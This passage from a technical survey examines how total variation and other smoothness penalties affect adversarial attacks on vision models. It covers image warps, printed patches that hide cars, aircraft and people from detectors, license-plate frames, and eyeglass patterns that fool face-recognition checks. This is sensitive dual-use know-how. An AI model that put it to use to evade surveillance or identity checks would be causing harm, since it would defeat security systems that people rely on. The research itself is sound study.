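The study did not vary the weight or include a warp without the penalty, so it cannot show that total variation made the images realistic. Its results also cannot be combined with the success rates above, which came from digits and CIFAR-10 images with a weight of 0.05, because the study used photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. For the photographs, an appendix describes searching weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 for the least deformation that still fooled the network. A smaller weight makes sense for them, since the penalty is a sum over about 87 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 image. The paper gives no success rate for the photographs,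 so no setting has both a realism score and a measured success rate.

Two later studies found the warp much easier to notice. Aydin and colleagues showed 77 people pairs of images, with no time limit, and asked whether the second image was the same as the original or slightly distorted. People called an identical copy "the same" 87.01% of the time, but a warped image only 50.51% of the time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, gave more than 20 people 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. Participants identified over 90% of the warped images as altered.

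Part of the disagreement comes from the task, since an image can look realistic at a glance and still differ visibly from the original in a careful comparison. The warps also seem to have differed. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's internal activations, averaged 0.021 for Aydin and colleagues' warps and 0.16 for Liu and colleagues'. The two teams used photographs from the same competition, and their scores for another attack were close (0.009 and 0.0135), so different scales are unlikely to explain the gap. The 90% figure probably describes unusually strong warps. Both teams were also promoting their own attacks, which did better in their studies.

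### Moving only the colour information

The attack by Aydin and colleagues warps colour but not brightness. It splits the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, applies the flow field to the colour channels, and recombines the three. People are less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, which is also why image compression discards more colour information.

This attack has no TV penalty. An optional version limits each component of a displacement to less than one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the unlimited version succeeded 98.1% of the time and the limited one 88.8%, compared with 97.3% for the original warp. In the study with 77 people, participants called the colour-warped images "the same" 77.53% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than images from the original warp. Choosing changes that are hard for people to see therefore hid the attack better than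 smoothing did, although participants judged only ten photographs.

The method needs a colourful image, so Aydin and colleagues left out the 1,467 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that had too little colour. Converting images to greyscale would remove the attack completely but would cut the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 93.7% to 86.3%.

### One warp for every image

In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on most images. They trained a generator network to produce one flow field and one pattern of added noise, and applied both to every image.

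They replaced the weighted penalty with a hard cap, because the best weight may differ between datasets and does not show how much distortion it allows. For each of the four directions, they take the root mean square of the differences between neighbouring displacements, and the largest of the four values may not exceed the cap. They enforce the cap by multiplying the whole flow field by a constant, which scales the differences by the same factor.

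Zhang and colleagues say that this measure is based on total variation, but it squares the differences before averaging them, so it penalises sudden jumps more heavily than total variation does. They also treat the cap as a limit on every pair of neighbours, but it only limits the average, so the pixels in a few pairs can still move far apart.

They judged by eye that some images looked distorted with a cap above 0.1 pixels, especially those with straight lines, which began to curve. They used 0.1 in their main tests. The table shows success rates for one network that classifies CIFAR-10 images and three that classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The noise limit is a fraction of the brightness range.

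| Network | Noise of 0.04 | Noise of 0.03 and warp | Noise of 0.04 and warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 84.25% | 86.86% | 89.59% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 94.80% | 97.00% | 99.24% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 95.15% | 96.74% | 99.03% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 90.60% | 94.42% | 97.82% |

Adding the warp raised the attack's success rate by about 4 to 7 percentage points at the same noise level. Combining the warp with a quarter less noise also gave slightly better results than the full noise alone. Most of the attack's strength still came from the noise, and nobody tested whether people found the combination harder to notice.

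### Local shuffling

Sun and colleagues concluded from the warped images that, whatever the weight, the attack mostly shuffled pixels within small regions, although the smoothly bent digits suggest that it changes shapes. In larger photographs, these regions looked blurred. The researchers suggest that local shuffling is already enough to fool the network where colours change sharply, and that nothing in the objective favours moving a whole shape, for example by rotating it.

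The way the penalty is calculated supports this explanation, since moving a small block incurs a smaller penalty than slightly rotating the whole image. But the claim cannot be true of every weight, because with a large enough weight, any difference between neighbouring displacements adds more to the loss than it removes, leaving only a shift of the whole image. The evidence is also visual, as Sun and colleagues did not measure how the size of the shuffled regions changed with the weight.

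Confining the warp to part of the image can even help hide it. The attack by Liu and colleagues first finds the most prominent object, warps only the pixels inside it, and enlarges the region if that fails. It caps the size of the displacements instead of using a TV penalty. It succeeded at least 99.86% of the time against each of five networks, and viewers judged 88.98% of its images unaltered.

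### Flow-based work in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often get smoothness from how they represent the flow. A spline, for example, is a smooth surface fitted through or near a few control points. If the optimiser can move only those points, it cannot send neighbouring pixels in opposite directions.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps radar images of vehicles with nine control points, one on the vehicle and eight around it. It uses displacement limits instead of a penalty, with a tighter limit on the vehicle because the networks rely heavily on the background. The attack succeeded 78.62% of the time on average over eight networks, compared with 74.11% for the best of eight other attacks. Against an adversarially trained network it succeeded 62.95% of the time, at least 12 points more than any other attack. As in the 2018 comparison, a limit on displacements is not equivalent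 to a limit on pixel changes. Producing such a warp in a real radar signal remains difficult.

Medical researchers use similar flows to align scans, usually penalising squared differences. For example, *FractMorph* (Kebriti et al., 2025) penalises the squared slopes of the displacement field to keep it smooth and realistic. As with colours, squaring penalises a sudden tear more than a gradual stretch.

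Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFFS*, turned the attack into a tool for planning facial feminisation surgery. They deform a 3D scan of a skull until several networks change their classification of its sex. To keep the deformation smooth, they combine a spline with penalties on squared slopes and squared second derivatives. When they removed the spline and the penalties together, the result collapsed into noise-like patterns. Smoothness was clearly necessary, but this test does not show how much the spline and the penalties each contributed. Unlike an ordinary attacker, they wanted people to agree with the networks. Eleven people saw the intended sex in 63% of the deformed skulls, compared with the correct sex in 81% of real skulls.

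Warps can also aid attacks that optimise a perturbation on a substitute model, because randomly distorting the image during the optimisation can help the perturbation work on other models. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares several such distortions. A simple change of perspective gave an average success rate of 80.7%, while spline warps stayed below 75% even at their best setting. Dense, smoothed displacement fields also did worse than the change of perspective. According to the paper, spline warps did worse because they bend straight lines, which distorts the structure of objects and makes the gradients less reliable.

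## How the weight of the penalty changes the strength of an attack

In experiments, a small TV weight often makes an attack stronger, while a larger one weakens it. The weakening is expected, because a larger weight pulls the optimiser away from its main objective. A simplified model explains the weakening, and a small extension of the model explains the initial gain.

### A worked example on a ring

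This model is an illustration and does not describe any real classifier. The pixels lie on a ring, so each has two neighbours. The attacker can change each pixel by at most $e$ in either direction. The classifier's score is linear: changing pixel $i$ by $r_i$ lowers the score for the correct answer by $a\,s_i\,r_i$. Here $a$ is the size of the sensitivity, which is the same everywhere, and $s_i$ is its sign, which flips every $L$ pixels. The attacker looks for the changes that maximise

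$$\sum_i a\,s_i\,r_i-\lambda\sum_i|r_{i+1}-r_i|$$

Without a penalty, the best choice is to change every pixel by the full amount in the harmful direction, which gains $ea$ per pixel. This pattern jumps between $e$ and $-e$ once every $L$ pixels. Each jump has a size of $2e$ and costs $2\lambda e$, so the net gain per pixel is

$$e\left(a-\frac{2\lambda}{L}\right)$$

The pattern improves the attack's objective, penalty included, only while the weight is below $aL/2$. This limit is $a/2$ for a pattern that flips at every pixel ($L=1$) and $4a$ for one that flips every eight pixels ($L=8$), so finer patterns disappear first as the weight increases.

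Weakening the pattern doesn't help, because halving every change halves both the gain and the penalty, unlike in denoising, where the squared error makes contrast fade gradually. The attacker could instead remove part of the pattern by giving one block of $L$ pixels the same sign as its neighbours. This lowers the gain by $2eaL$ and removes two jumps, which saves $4\lambda e$, so it helps only when the weight is above $aL/2$, the same limit as before.

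Suppose that half of the ring has $L=1$ and the other half has $L=8$. The attack keeps its full strength until the weight reaches $a/2$, where it drops to about half, and it falls to zero at $4a$. A real network responds to patterns of many sizes and is not linear, so the attack's strength should fall more gradually.

### The 2026 sweep on aerial vehicle patches

The most detailed test of the weight comes from *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee. They tried to hide cars from YOLOv3, a detector they adapted to overhead images, by placing three patterned strips around each car. They optimised the strips at seven TV weights and kept the weight on the non-printability score fixed.

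Their measure is the average objectness reduction rate. If the detector gives a car an objectness score of $s$ without the patch and $\hat s$ with it, the reduction is

$$\frac{s-\hat s}{s}$$

and the rate is the average over all detected cars. A fall from 0.9 to 0.18, for example, is a reduction of 80%. Woo and Lee measured it on ordinary test images and again after adding artificial weather effects such as fog, rain and snow.

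| TV weight | Reduction, ordinary images | Reduction, weather effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% | 36.8% |
| 1.0 | 80.8% | 71.3% |
| 2.5 | 79.4% | 71.8% |
| 4.0 | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| 5.5 | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| 20.0 | 53.5% | 56.3% |
| 40.0 | 47.2% | 53.2% |

Weights of 1.0 and 2.5 produced the strongest attacks, and the difference between them is too small to matter. A weight between 0 and 1.0 could produce a stronger attack, but none in that range were tested.

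Strips optimised without the penalty did surprisingly poorly. They reduced objectness by only about 13 percentage points more than strips with a random pattern, which reduced it by 20.65% on ordinary images. Even strips made at a weight of 40, which were almost a single colour, did better.

A larger reduction in objectness does not always mean a lower mean average precision (mAP). In another of Woo and Lee's tests, strips that reduced objectness by 85.51% left the detector with an mAP of 7.46%, while strips with a smaller reduction of 79.37% left the detector with an mAP of only 4.93%. The sweep gives only objectness, so the best weight for lowering mAP could be different.

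The sweep was also entirely digital, and the best weight might change after printing. The ranking of designs did change when Woo and Lee printed some patches. In the digital tests, the strips had beaten patches on the car's roof. On a real street, the strips reduced objectness to 43% and 75% of its normal level for two cars, while roof patches reduced it to between 20% and 34%.

### Sweeps on printed patches, palmprints and robots

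*CBA* (2023) tested different weights on printed patches. The attack hides aircraft from overhead cameras by changing only the background around them. The researchers made patches with weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150 and printed them for 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400. They found that patches with too little smoothing lost strength when printed and photographed, while too much smoothing simplified the pattern and weakened the attack.

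They chose a weight of 1.5, at which the SSD detector found none of the 18 aircraft with a confidence above 0.2. Without patches, its average confidence was 0.996. This is direct evidence that the strength of a physical attack rises and then falls as the weight increases, but it comes from one detector and a model scene. The tested weights also increase in tenfold steps, so the best value could be anywhere between 0.15 and 15.

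The useful range seems to be much narrower for palmprints. *CAAP* (2026) describes a cross-shaped patch that makes a recognition system misidentify a person's palm. In digital tests on three networks, the average success rate was highest at a weight of 0.00002. At larger weights the rate fluctuated and sometimes collapsed, mainly because of one of the networks. *CAAP* attributes this to the fine texture that palmprint recognition depends on. In the ring model, a network that depends on fine texture would have a small $L$.

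The best weight is tiny even for this attack. If the patch is a grid of 30 by 30 greyscale pixels, its total variation cannot exceed 1,740, the score of a black-and-white checkerboard, so the penalty cannot exceed about 0.035. The penalty may still have an effect because the attack term is zero for any image where the wrong answer leads by a set margin, and then only the other terms affect the patch.

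An attack can still work with a large TV weight. *TRAP* (2026) uses patches to mislead robot-control models that write out their reasoning before acting. Raising the TV weight from 0.5 to 100 cut the share of high frequencies in the patches by 98.7%, but the patches still worked. The models presumably respond to large shapes as well as fine detail.

### Removing the penalty altogether

Many papers compare only two settings, with and without the penalty. Their results disagree.

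The largest effect appears in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), which tests a patterned frame around a car's number plate. One version is meant to make a plate reader misread the plate, and the other is meant to make it report a specific other plate. Without the TV term, the number of correct readings in digital tests nearly doubled with the first version, and the second version almost never worked.

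*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a smaller and less even effect. The table gives detection scores under attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Detector | With the TV penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 23.61 | 25.04 |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.27 | 37.81 |
| SSD | 32.08 | 31.87 |

The penalty helped considerably against one detector and made little difference against the other two, including SSD. The researchers had optimised the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN but not on SSD, so in this test the penalty did not help the patch work on a new model.

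Bagley and colleagues found that the TV weight had almost no effect in digital tests. They compared two groups of patches that hide people from a detector, one made with a weight of 2.5 and the other with a weight of zero, and the average objectness scores were about the same. Because they compared groups of patches, a single lucky or unlucky training run is less likely to explain the result.

### Filter width in SmoothFool

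*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) controls smoothness with a blur filter instead of a TV penalty, but it still measures how strong an attack on a classifier remains when the perturbation has to be very smooth.

The method starts with DeepFool, an earlier attack that finds nearly the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. Suppose that it turns the image $x$ into $x_p$. The program computes a list of slopes $w$ at $x_p$, which gives the effect of each pixel on the wrong answer's lead over the right one. It blurs this list with a filter of width $\sigma$ to get a smooth version $\tilde w$, and scales the result:

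$$r=\frac{w\cdot(x_p-x)}{w\cdot\tilde w}\,\tilde w$$

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the network were linear near the image, adding the perturbation $r$ would bring the image exactly to the point where the network's answer changes. The network is not linear there, so the program repeats the process until the answer changes.

Smoothness weakens an attack by shrinking the denominator, $w\cdot\tilde w$. When the slopes change sign at almost every pixel, blurring mixes positive and negative values, and $w\cdot\tilde w$ becomes small. The perturbation then has to be much larger, and the attack fails once it would need pixels darker than black or brighter than white.

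For each set of images, the table gives the widest filter, in pixels, at which the attack still fooled the most resistant network tested on 100% or 20% of the images.

| Images | Width at 100% | Width at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 124.4 |
| ImageNet | 19.3 | 165.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded half the time at a width of 32.8, about the width of the image. A perturbation this smooth is almost a uniform tint. Some categories were much more sensitive to tints than others. At a width of 100, the attack fooled one network on 52.1% of the bird pictures but only 6.5% of the car pictures.

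These success rates come with larger perturbations. Dabouei and colleagues describe perturbations made at a width of 2 as only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's, but their figures show a ratio of between 1.1 and 2.3 on ImageNet and about 8 on CIFAR-10. They argue that the extra size matters less because people notice smooth changes less easily, but they did not test this on people.

SmoothFool also compares its method with a smoothness penalty, using a version of the eyeglasses attack by Sharif and colleagues that replaces total variation with the squared size of whatever a slight blur would remove. On ImageNet, this version fooled the networks between 58% and 66% of the time, while SmoothFool at a width of 2 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time with smoother perturbations. A smoothness penalty therefore weakens an attack partly because of how the optimiser searches. The comparison may favour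 SmoothFool, however, because its developers built the competing version and chose its weights to make the perturbations as smooth as possible.

### Why strength can rise before it falls

At a weight of zero, the objective is the main loss alone. If the optimiser finds the best possible pattern, no other weight can produce a stronger one under the same conditions. Any improvement from a nonzero weight must therefore come from a difference between training and testing, or from the optimiser's failure to find the best pattern at zero.

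Loss of detail is the most common difference. To illustrate it with the ring, suppose the optimiser can choose between two patterns. The fine pattern flips at every pixel and has a sensitivity of 2, and the coarse pattern flips every eight pixels and has a sensitivity of 1. For changes of size $e$, their net gains per pixel are $e(2-2\lambda)$ and $e(1-\lambda/4)$. These gains are equal at a weight $\lambda$ of about 0.57, and the coarse pattern's gain falls to zero at a weight of 4. Suppose also that a camera averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, which turns the fine pattern into uniform grey but leaves the coarse one unchanged.

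| Weight | Pattern chosen | Gain per pixel on the digital image | Gain per pixel after the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Fine | $2e$ | 0 |
| 0.57 to 4 | Coarse | $e$ | $e$ |
| Above 4 | None | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the penalty's weight only weakens the attack on the exact digital image. When the image is photographed, the attack first gets stronger and then weaker as the weight increases. Without a penalty, the optimiser uses the whole allowance of $e$ on fine detail that the camera destroys. A moderate penalty makes it use the coarse pattern instead, which survives the camera, and a large penalty removes that pattern too.

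Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of reversal in *Ti-Patch*. They used adversarial patches to raise the ratings given by a network that scores image and video quality on a 100-point scale. On 500 digital images, adding TV and non-printability terms lowered the average gain from 16.07 to 15.50 points. In a stronger version of the attack, adding both terms and random changes in brightness lowered it from 30.19 to 28.85.

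They then printed eight patches and filmed them with a phone from 22 to 28 centimetres away. The patch that had scored 28.85 on the computer raised the rating most, ahead of the one that had scored 30.19. The terms had slightly weakened the attack on the computer but seem to have strengthened it in front of the camera. But the two patches differed in three ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from total variation.

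Printing also adds errors, which Sharif and colleagues found were far larger than a typical digital perturbation. For a similar reason, *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses a TV penalty to keep the patch from overfitting to the digital setting.

Resizing can destroy detail even when no camera is involved. In Woo and Lee's tests, the program pastes the strips, each designed at 400 by 25 pixels, into the image and then shrinks the image to 256 by 256 pixels for the detector. Much of the strips' fine detail is lost, which may explain why the penalty helped so much in a purely digital test.

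Lost detail does not fully explain why the penalty can help, because the patch was also shrunk during training and the optimiser could have learned to avoid detail that would disappear. Without the penalty, the optimiser may have searched badly. The patch changes size and angle at every step, so the detector gives individual pixels weak and inconsistent signals. The penalty pulls neighbouring pixels towards the same colour, which could help them form areas large enough to have an effect. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* similarly suggests that its attack probably works because it can build large patterns that survive changes in distance and angle. Nobody has yet separated the effect of a better search from the effect of lost detail.

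An attack can also be trained on one model and tested on another. Dabouei and colleagues used the VGG16 network to make a single perturbation for all images, then tried it on other networks. They kept the largest permitted change per pixel the same at every filter width.

| Filter width | VGG16 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 64.8% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
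| 1 | 79.6% | 66.0% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 69.9% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 68.7% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Smoothing helped on all four networks, and on two of them the success rate peaked at a width of 5. It probably helped partly because networks respond more similarly to broad patterns than to fine ones. Dabouei and colleagues attribute the decline at larger widths to the limit on the perturbation's size, since a smoother perturbation has to be larger to have the same effect.

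The best weight therefore depends on how much detail the image loses between the optimiser and the model. Low-resolution cameras and long distances should favour a larger weight, while a sharp image of a palm should favour a smaller one. The best weight may also change during training. Strong texture constraints at the start make the attack hard to optimise, but weak ones later leave the patch conspicuous, so *The Outline of Deception* increases them gradually.

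### Measuring strength and realism together

A weaker attack might be worthwhile if the patch looked more ordinary. Researchers would have to measure attack strength and realism on the same patches to judge that tradeoff, and few have tried.

In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) print a patch on a T-shirt to hide the wearer from a detector. The patch is designed to look like a picture of a dog. Its objective combines a detection term (weight 1), a term that rewards similarity to the chosen picture (weight 4) and a TV penalty (weight 0.5). They removed each term in turn.

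Without the TV penalty, the colours in the patch changed more sharply. Guesmi and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the patch smoother and more natural, but they don't report how strong the patch is without it. Without the similarity term, which makes the patch look like a dog, the patch turned into conspicuous noise and became stronger against this detector, whose mAP was 2.54%, compared with 6.54% for the full method.

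The choice of picture mattered more. A patch that resembled a bicycle lowered the same detector's mAP to 18.43%, while one that resembled a cat lowered it only to 42.67%. All of these patches used the same kind of objective, so how much realism weakens the attack depends heavily on what the patch has to look like.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, approached the question from the other side. They held strength constant and measured how the perturbation changed. Their attacks have no TV penalty. Instead, they limit the size of the perturbation $\delta$ with the norm

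$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_k|\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes. With $p=2$, it applies to the square root of the sum of their squares, so one large change uses more of the limit than several small ones with the same total. Low values of $p$ therefore tend to produce sparse perturbations, which concentrate the change in a few pixels, and high values spread it out.

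Duhme and colleagues varied $p$ from 1 to 2 for nine networks and four sets of images. For every combination, they set the limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They computed two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness. For two of the smoothness measures, they blurred the perturbation by different amounts and recorded how much it changed. For the third, they tested how well each pixel could be predicted from the brightness and slopes of its neighbours.

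Smoothness increased with $p$ but levelled off near 1.4. Sparsity peaked around 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was usually a $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5. It was near 1.3 for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and somewhat higher for most transformers, which compare distant parts of the image. Attacks of equal strength can therefore differ in smoothness.

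Part of the increase in smoothness may come from the way Duhme and colleagues measure it. Their formulas, like total variation, do not divide by the size of the perturbation, so a fainter version of the same pattern scores as smoother. Dabouei and colleagues avoid the problem by also reporting roughness as a share of the perturbation's total power.

The table shows what each study measured. "Computed" means a formula produced the score, and "by eye" means the researchers gave their own impression.

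| Study | What varied | Strength | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | TV weight | Objectness, digital | By eye |
| *CBA* | TV weight | Detection of model aircraft, printed | Smoothness by eye |
| *CAAP* | TV weight | Success rate, digital | Not measured |
| *TRAP* | TV weight | Reported as still effective | High frequencies, computed |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | TV and other terms together | Quality rating, digital and filmed | Not measured |
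| Dabouei and colleagues | Filter width | Success rate, digital | Roughness, computed |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Terms removed | mAP, but not for the TV term | By eye |
| Duhme and colleagues | Norm | Held constant | Smoothness and sparsity, computed |

None of these experiments included human judgments of whether the results looked ordinary, so they measure smoothness at best, and realism only informally. The studies of warped images did include human judgments, but they did not compare several TV weights. The sweeps can therefore show which weight makes an attack strongest, but not how much realism an attacker gains by raising the weight further.

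## Why smooth patterns can look unnatural, and the penalties proposed instead

Total variation compares a pattern's pixels only with each other, so it doesn't measure whether the pattern suits the surface it covers. A plain grey square has a total variation of zero, the lowest possible score, even though it would stand out on a striped shirt, while a photograph of grass that would blend into a lawn has a high total variation.

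### A score that ignores the surroundings

Suppose a row of grass has brightness values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and an attacker covers it with one of two strips.

| Strip | Total variation of the strip | Total variation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A strip that copies the surrounding grass is invisible, but a TV penalty on the strip favours a smoother one, which looks like a bare patch in the lawn. Makers of printed patches usually apply the penalty to the patch alone, because they don't know what will surround it.

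Penalising the change instead solves this case but not others. People can easily see a faint, smooth band across a clear sky, but not scattered specks of the same strength in gravel. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compares the problem to digital watermarking, which hides a signal in a picture. Textured areas and outlines can hide a strong signal, but even a weak one is visible in flat areas.

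There is also direct evidence that people can tell smooth adversarial patterns from real designs. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 301 people saw pictures of eyeglass frames that differed only in colouring. Each person labelled 15 real designs and 15 adversarial ones as either real or made by an algorithm. They labelled the real designs as real 61% of the time, but did so only 34% of the time for patterns made by the researchers' 2016 method for printing, which includes the TV penalty. The rate was 31% for digital patterns made by the same method without the TV and printability terms.

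The three-point difference is small, and the two sets of patterns also differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence of the penalty's effect. The gap between 34% and 61% is more informative because it shows that smooth, printable colours are far from enough to make a pattern look like a real product. Before this study, Sharif and colleagues had also tried generating symmetric and repetitive patterns, with limited success, partly because real frames are not always symmetric.

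Attackers have proposed many replacements for the TV penalty. Some may only trade attack strength for smoothness, which changing the TV penalty's weight would also do. A replacement is an improvement if it makes a pattern look more ordinary at the same strength, or makes it stronger without making it more conspicuous.

### Smoothing guided by the attacked image

Zhang and colleagues let the original image determine where a perturbation may be rough. They give each pair of neighbouring pixels $i$ and $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, which is large if the two have similar colours in the original. Apart from a rescaling of each pixel, the penalty on a perturbation $r$ is

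$$\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,|r_i-r_j|^2$$

Suppose the weight is $e^{-d/0.1}$, where $d$ is the difference in colour between neighbouring pixels. Two sky pixels that differ by 0.01 have a weight of 0.90. A sky pixel and its neighbour on a roof might differ by 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.007. The penalty for the same jump in the perturbation is therefore about 134 times as large within the sky as at the edge of the roof.

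The weights almost turn the penalty off where the image has edges, much like the switches that Geman and Geman placed between pixels.

Each term links only nearby pixels, so the penalty would take many steps to smooth a large area. Zhang and colleagues therefore smooth the whole perturbation at every step. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted list of numbers $z$, and a function $\hat s$ turns it into a perturbation that is smooth wherever the image $x$ is smooth. Leaving out the step that keeps brightness in range, the objective is

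$$\lambda\,\|\hat s(z)\|^2+\ell\big(x+\hat s(z)\big)$$

The first term measures the size of the perturbation, and the second is the attack loss. This version has no separate roughness penalty, because every candidate perturbation has already been through the smoothing function.

*Smooth adversarial examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, tests the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. The researchers built the smoothing into the Carlini-Wagner attack as described above, but for the PGD attack they used a quicker version that only smooths the gradient at each step. The size in the table is the square root of the sum of squared changes, averaged over successful attacks.

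| Attack | Success, InceptionV3 | Size | Success, ResNetV2-50 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 4.91 | 99% | 9.84 |
| Carlini-Wagner, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 | 98% | 5.99 |
| PGD | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 3.63 |
| PGD, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 | 93% | 4.80 |

Smoothing shrank the Carlini-Wagner perturbations by almost 40% and barely lowered their success rate. Zhang and colleagues call this surprising because they expected an extra constraint to make the results worse. A constraint cannot improve on the best unconstrained solution, so the search without smoothing must have stopped well short of it. Plain PGD produced smaller perturbations than either version of Carlini-Wagner, which supports this explanation.

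Zhang and colleagues estimated visibility with a formula called most apparent distortion, which matched people's ratings best of the fifteen formulas compared in an earlier study. The smoothed Carlini-Wagner image scored better than the ordinary one for 93% of the photographs. The researchers do not give a similar figure against plain PGD, the stronger competitor, and they did not ask people to judge the images.

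Smoothing made attacks less successful against some defended networks. It lowered the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 95% to 75% against an adversarially trained InceptionV3, although it raised the rate from 93% to 99% on handwritten digits. The researchers also tested images made for one network on a version of that network that filters its input first. The attack succeeded 68% of the time with smoothing and 82% without, but the smoothed perturbations were much smaller. Counting only perturbations of size 5 or less, the success rate was 67% with smoothing and 50% without.

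Guided smoothing is therefore stronger than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack and is estimated to be less visible, at least against undefended networks. However, it takes 205 seconds per image instead of 47. It also needs the exact image in advance, so it does not suit a printed patch that will be filmed against changing backgrounds.

### A penalty that starts beyond a threshold

Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, object to the TV penalty because it restricts every pixel from the first step. The penalty also discourages small areas whose colour differs strongly from the rest, even if those areas are smooth inside. Their replacement applies to a pixel only once its value is far enough from a starting value.

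If $p_{i,j}$ is the distance of a pixel from its starting value, and the switch $M_{i,j}$ is 1 when that distance reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{M_{i+1,j}M_{i,j}(p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j})^2+M_{i,j+1}M_{i,j}(p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j})^2}$$

A difference counts only if both pixels have passed the threshold. The table applies this rule to single rows with a starting value of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2.

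| Row | Total variation | Threshold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The new penalty is zero for the small block of uniform colour in the first row, as intended. But it is also zero for the single bright speck in the third row, which is the kind of noise that total variation was meant to remove.

The patterns made with the threshold penalty were still fairly smooth. Their average total variation was 20.93, compared with 39.31 for patterns made without a penalty. This was only about 8% higher than the 19.39 average with the TV penalty.

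Singh and colleagues tested the method on systems that compare a person's face with a printed photograph, as in a passport check. They added an eyeglass-shaped pattern to one person's photograph so that the systems would match it to someone else. They printed the altered images and photographed the prints under two brightness levels and two colours of light, moving the camera through an arc of about 45 degrees.

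On average, printed attacks made with the threshold penalty succeeded 1.17 times as often as those made with the TV penalty when the attacker knew the network, and 1.97 times as often when the network was unfamiliar. Digital attacks on unfamiliar networks succeeded 2.88 times as often with the threshold penalty as with the TV penalty, and 1.80 times as often as with no penalty. The TV penalty therefore weakened these digital attacks, reducing their success rate to about 63% of the rate with no penalty.

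The researchers also measured how often patterns that had worked digitally still worked after printing, to separate survival in print from digital strength. Averaged over four attack algorithms, the rate was 30% with no penalty, 36% with the TV penalty and 39% with the threshold penalty, though the TV penalty did better than the threshold penalty with one of the four. Smoothness seems to have helped patterns survive printing, and the threshold seems to have added little to that. Most of the threshold penalty's advantage probably came from leaving the optimiser more freedom to find a strong pattern.

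The new patterns are stronger at nearly the same smoothness, which is more than changing the penalty's weight usually achieves. But Singh and colleagues did not ask people to judge how natural the new patterns looked, and there is little reason to expect a difference.

They also combined the eyeglass pattern with faint noise over the rest of the face, which raised the success of printed attacks to 2.39 times that of the TV method on known networks and 4.74 times on unfamiliar ones. When they tested noise alone at seven strengths, stronger noise survived printing better but was easier to see.

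### Flat regions with hard borders

Bagley and colleagues build their patches from superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. An algorithm called SLIC assigns each pixel $x$ to the group whose centre $\mu$ is nearest, using a distance that combines position and colour:

$$D(x,\mu)=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$$

Here $D_s$ is the distance across the patch, $D_c$ is the difference in colour, and $\omega$ sets how much position counts. Every pixel then takes the average colour of its group.

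Earlier attackers had fixed the groups before training. Bagley and colleagues recompute them at every step, so the borders can move as the patch changes. To calculate the slopes, they assume that a tiny change in colour does not move a pixel to another group. Each pixel receives the average slope of its group, so all the pixels in a group change in the same direction.

Grouping pixels is meant to help patches remain effective when resized. A patch of 300 by 300 pixels with 3,600 groups has 25 pixels per group on average. If a camera or program shrinks it to 60 by 60, each group still covers about one pixel.

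Bagley and colleagues say that the TV penalty produces only gradual changes of colour, while superpixels have hard borders. Their description better fits a penalty on squared differences, since true total variation also favours flat areas and allows sharp edges. The practical difference is that superpixels force every region to be flat, while a TV penalty only encourages flatness.

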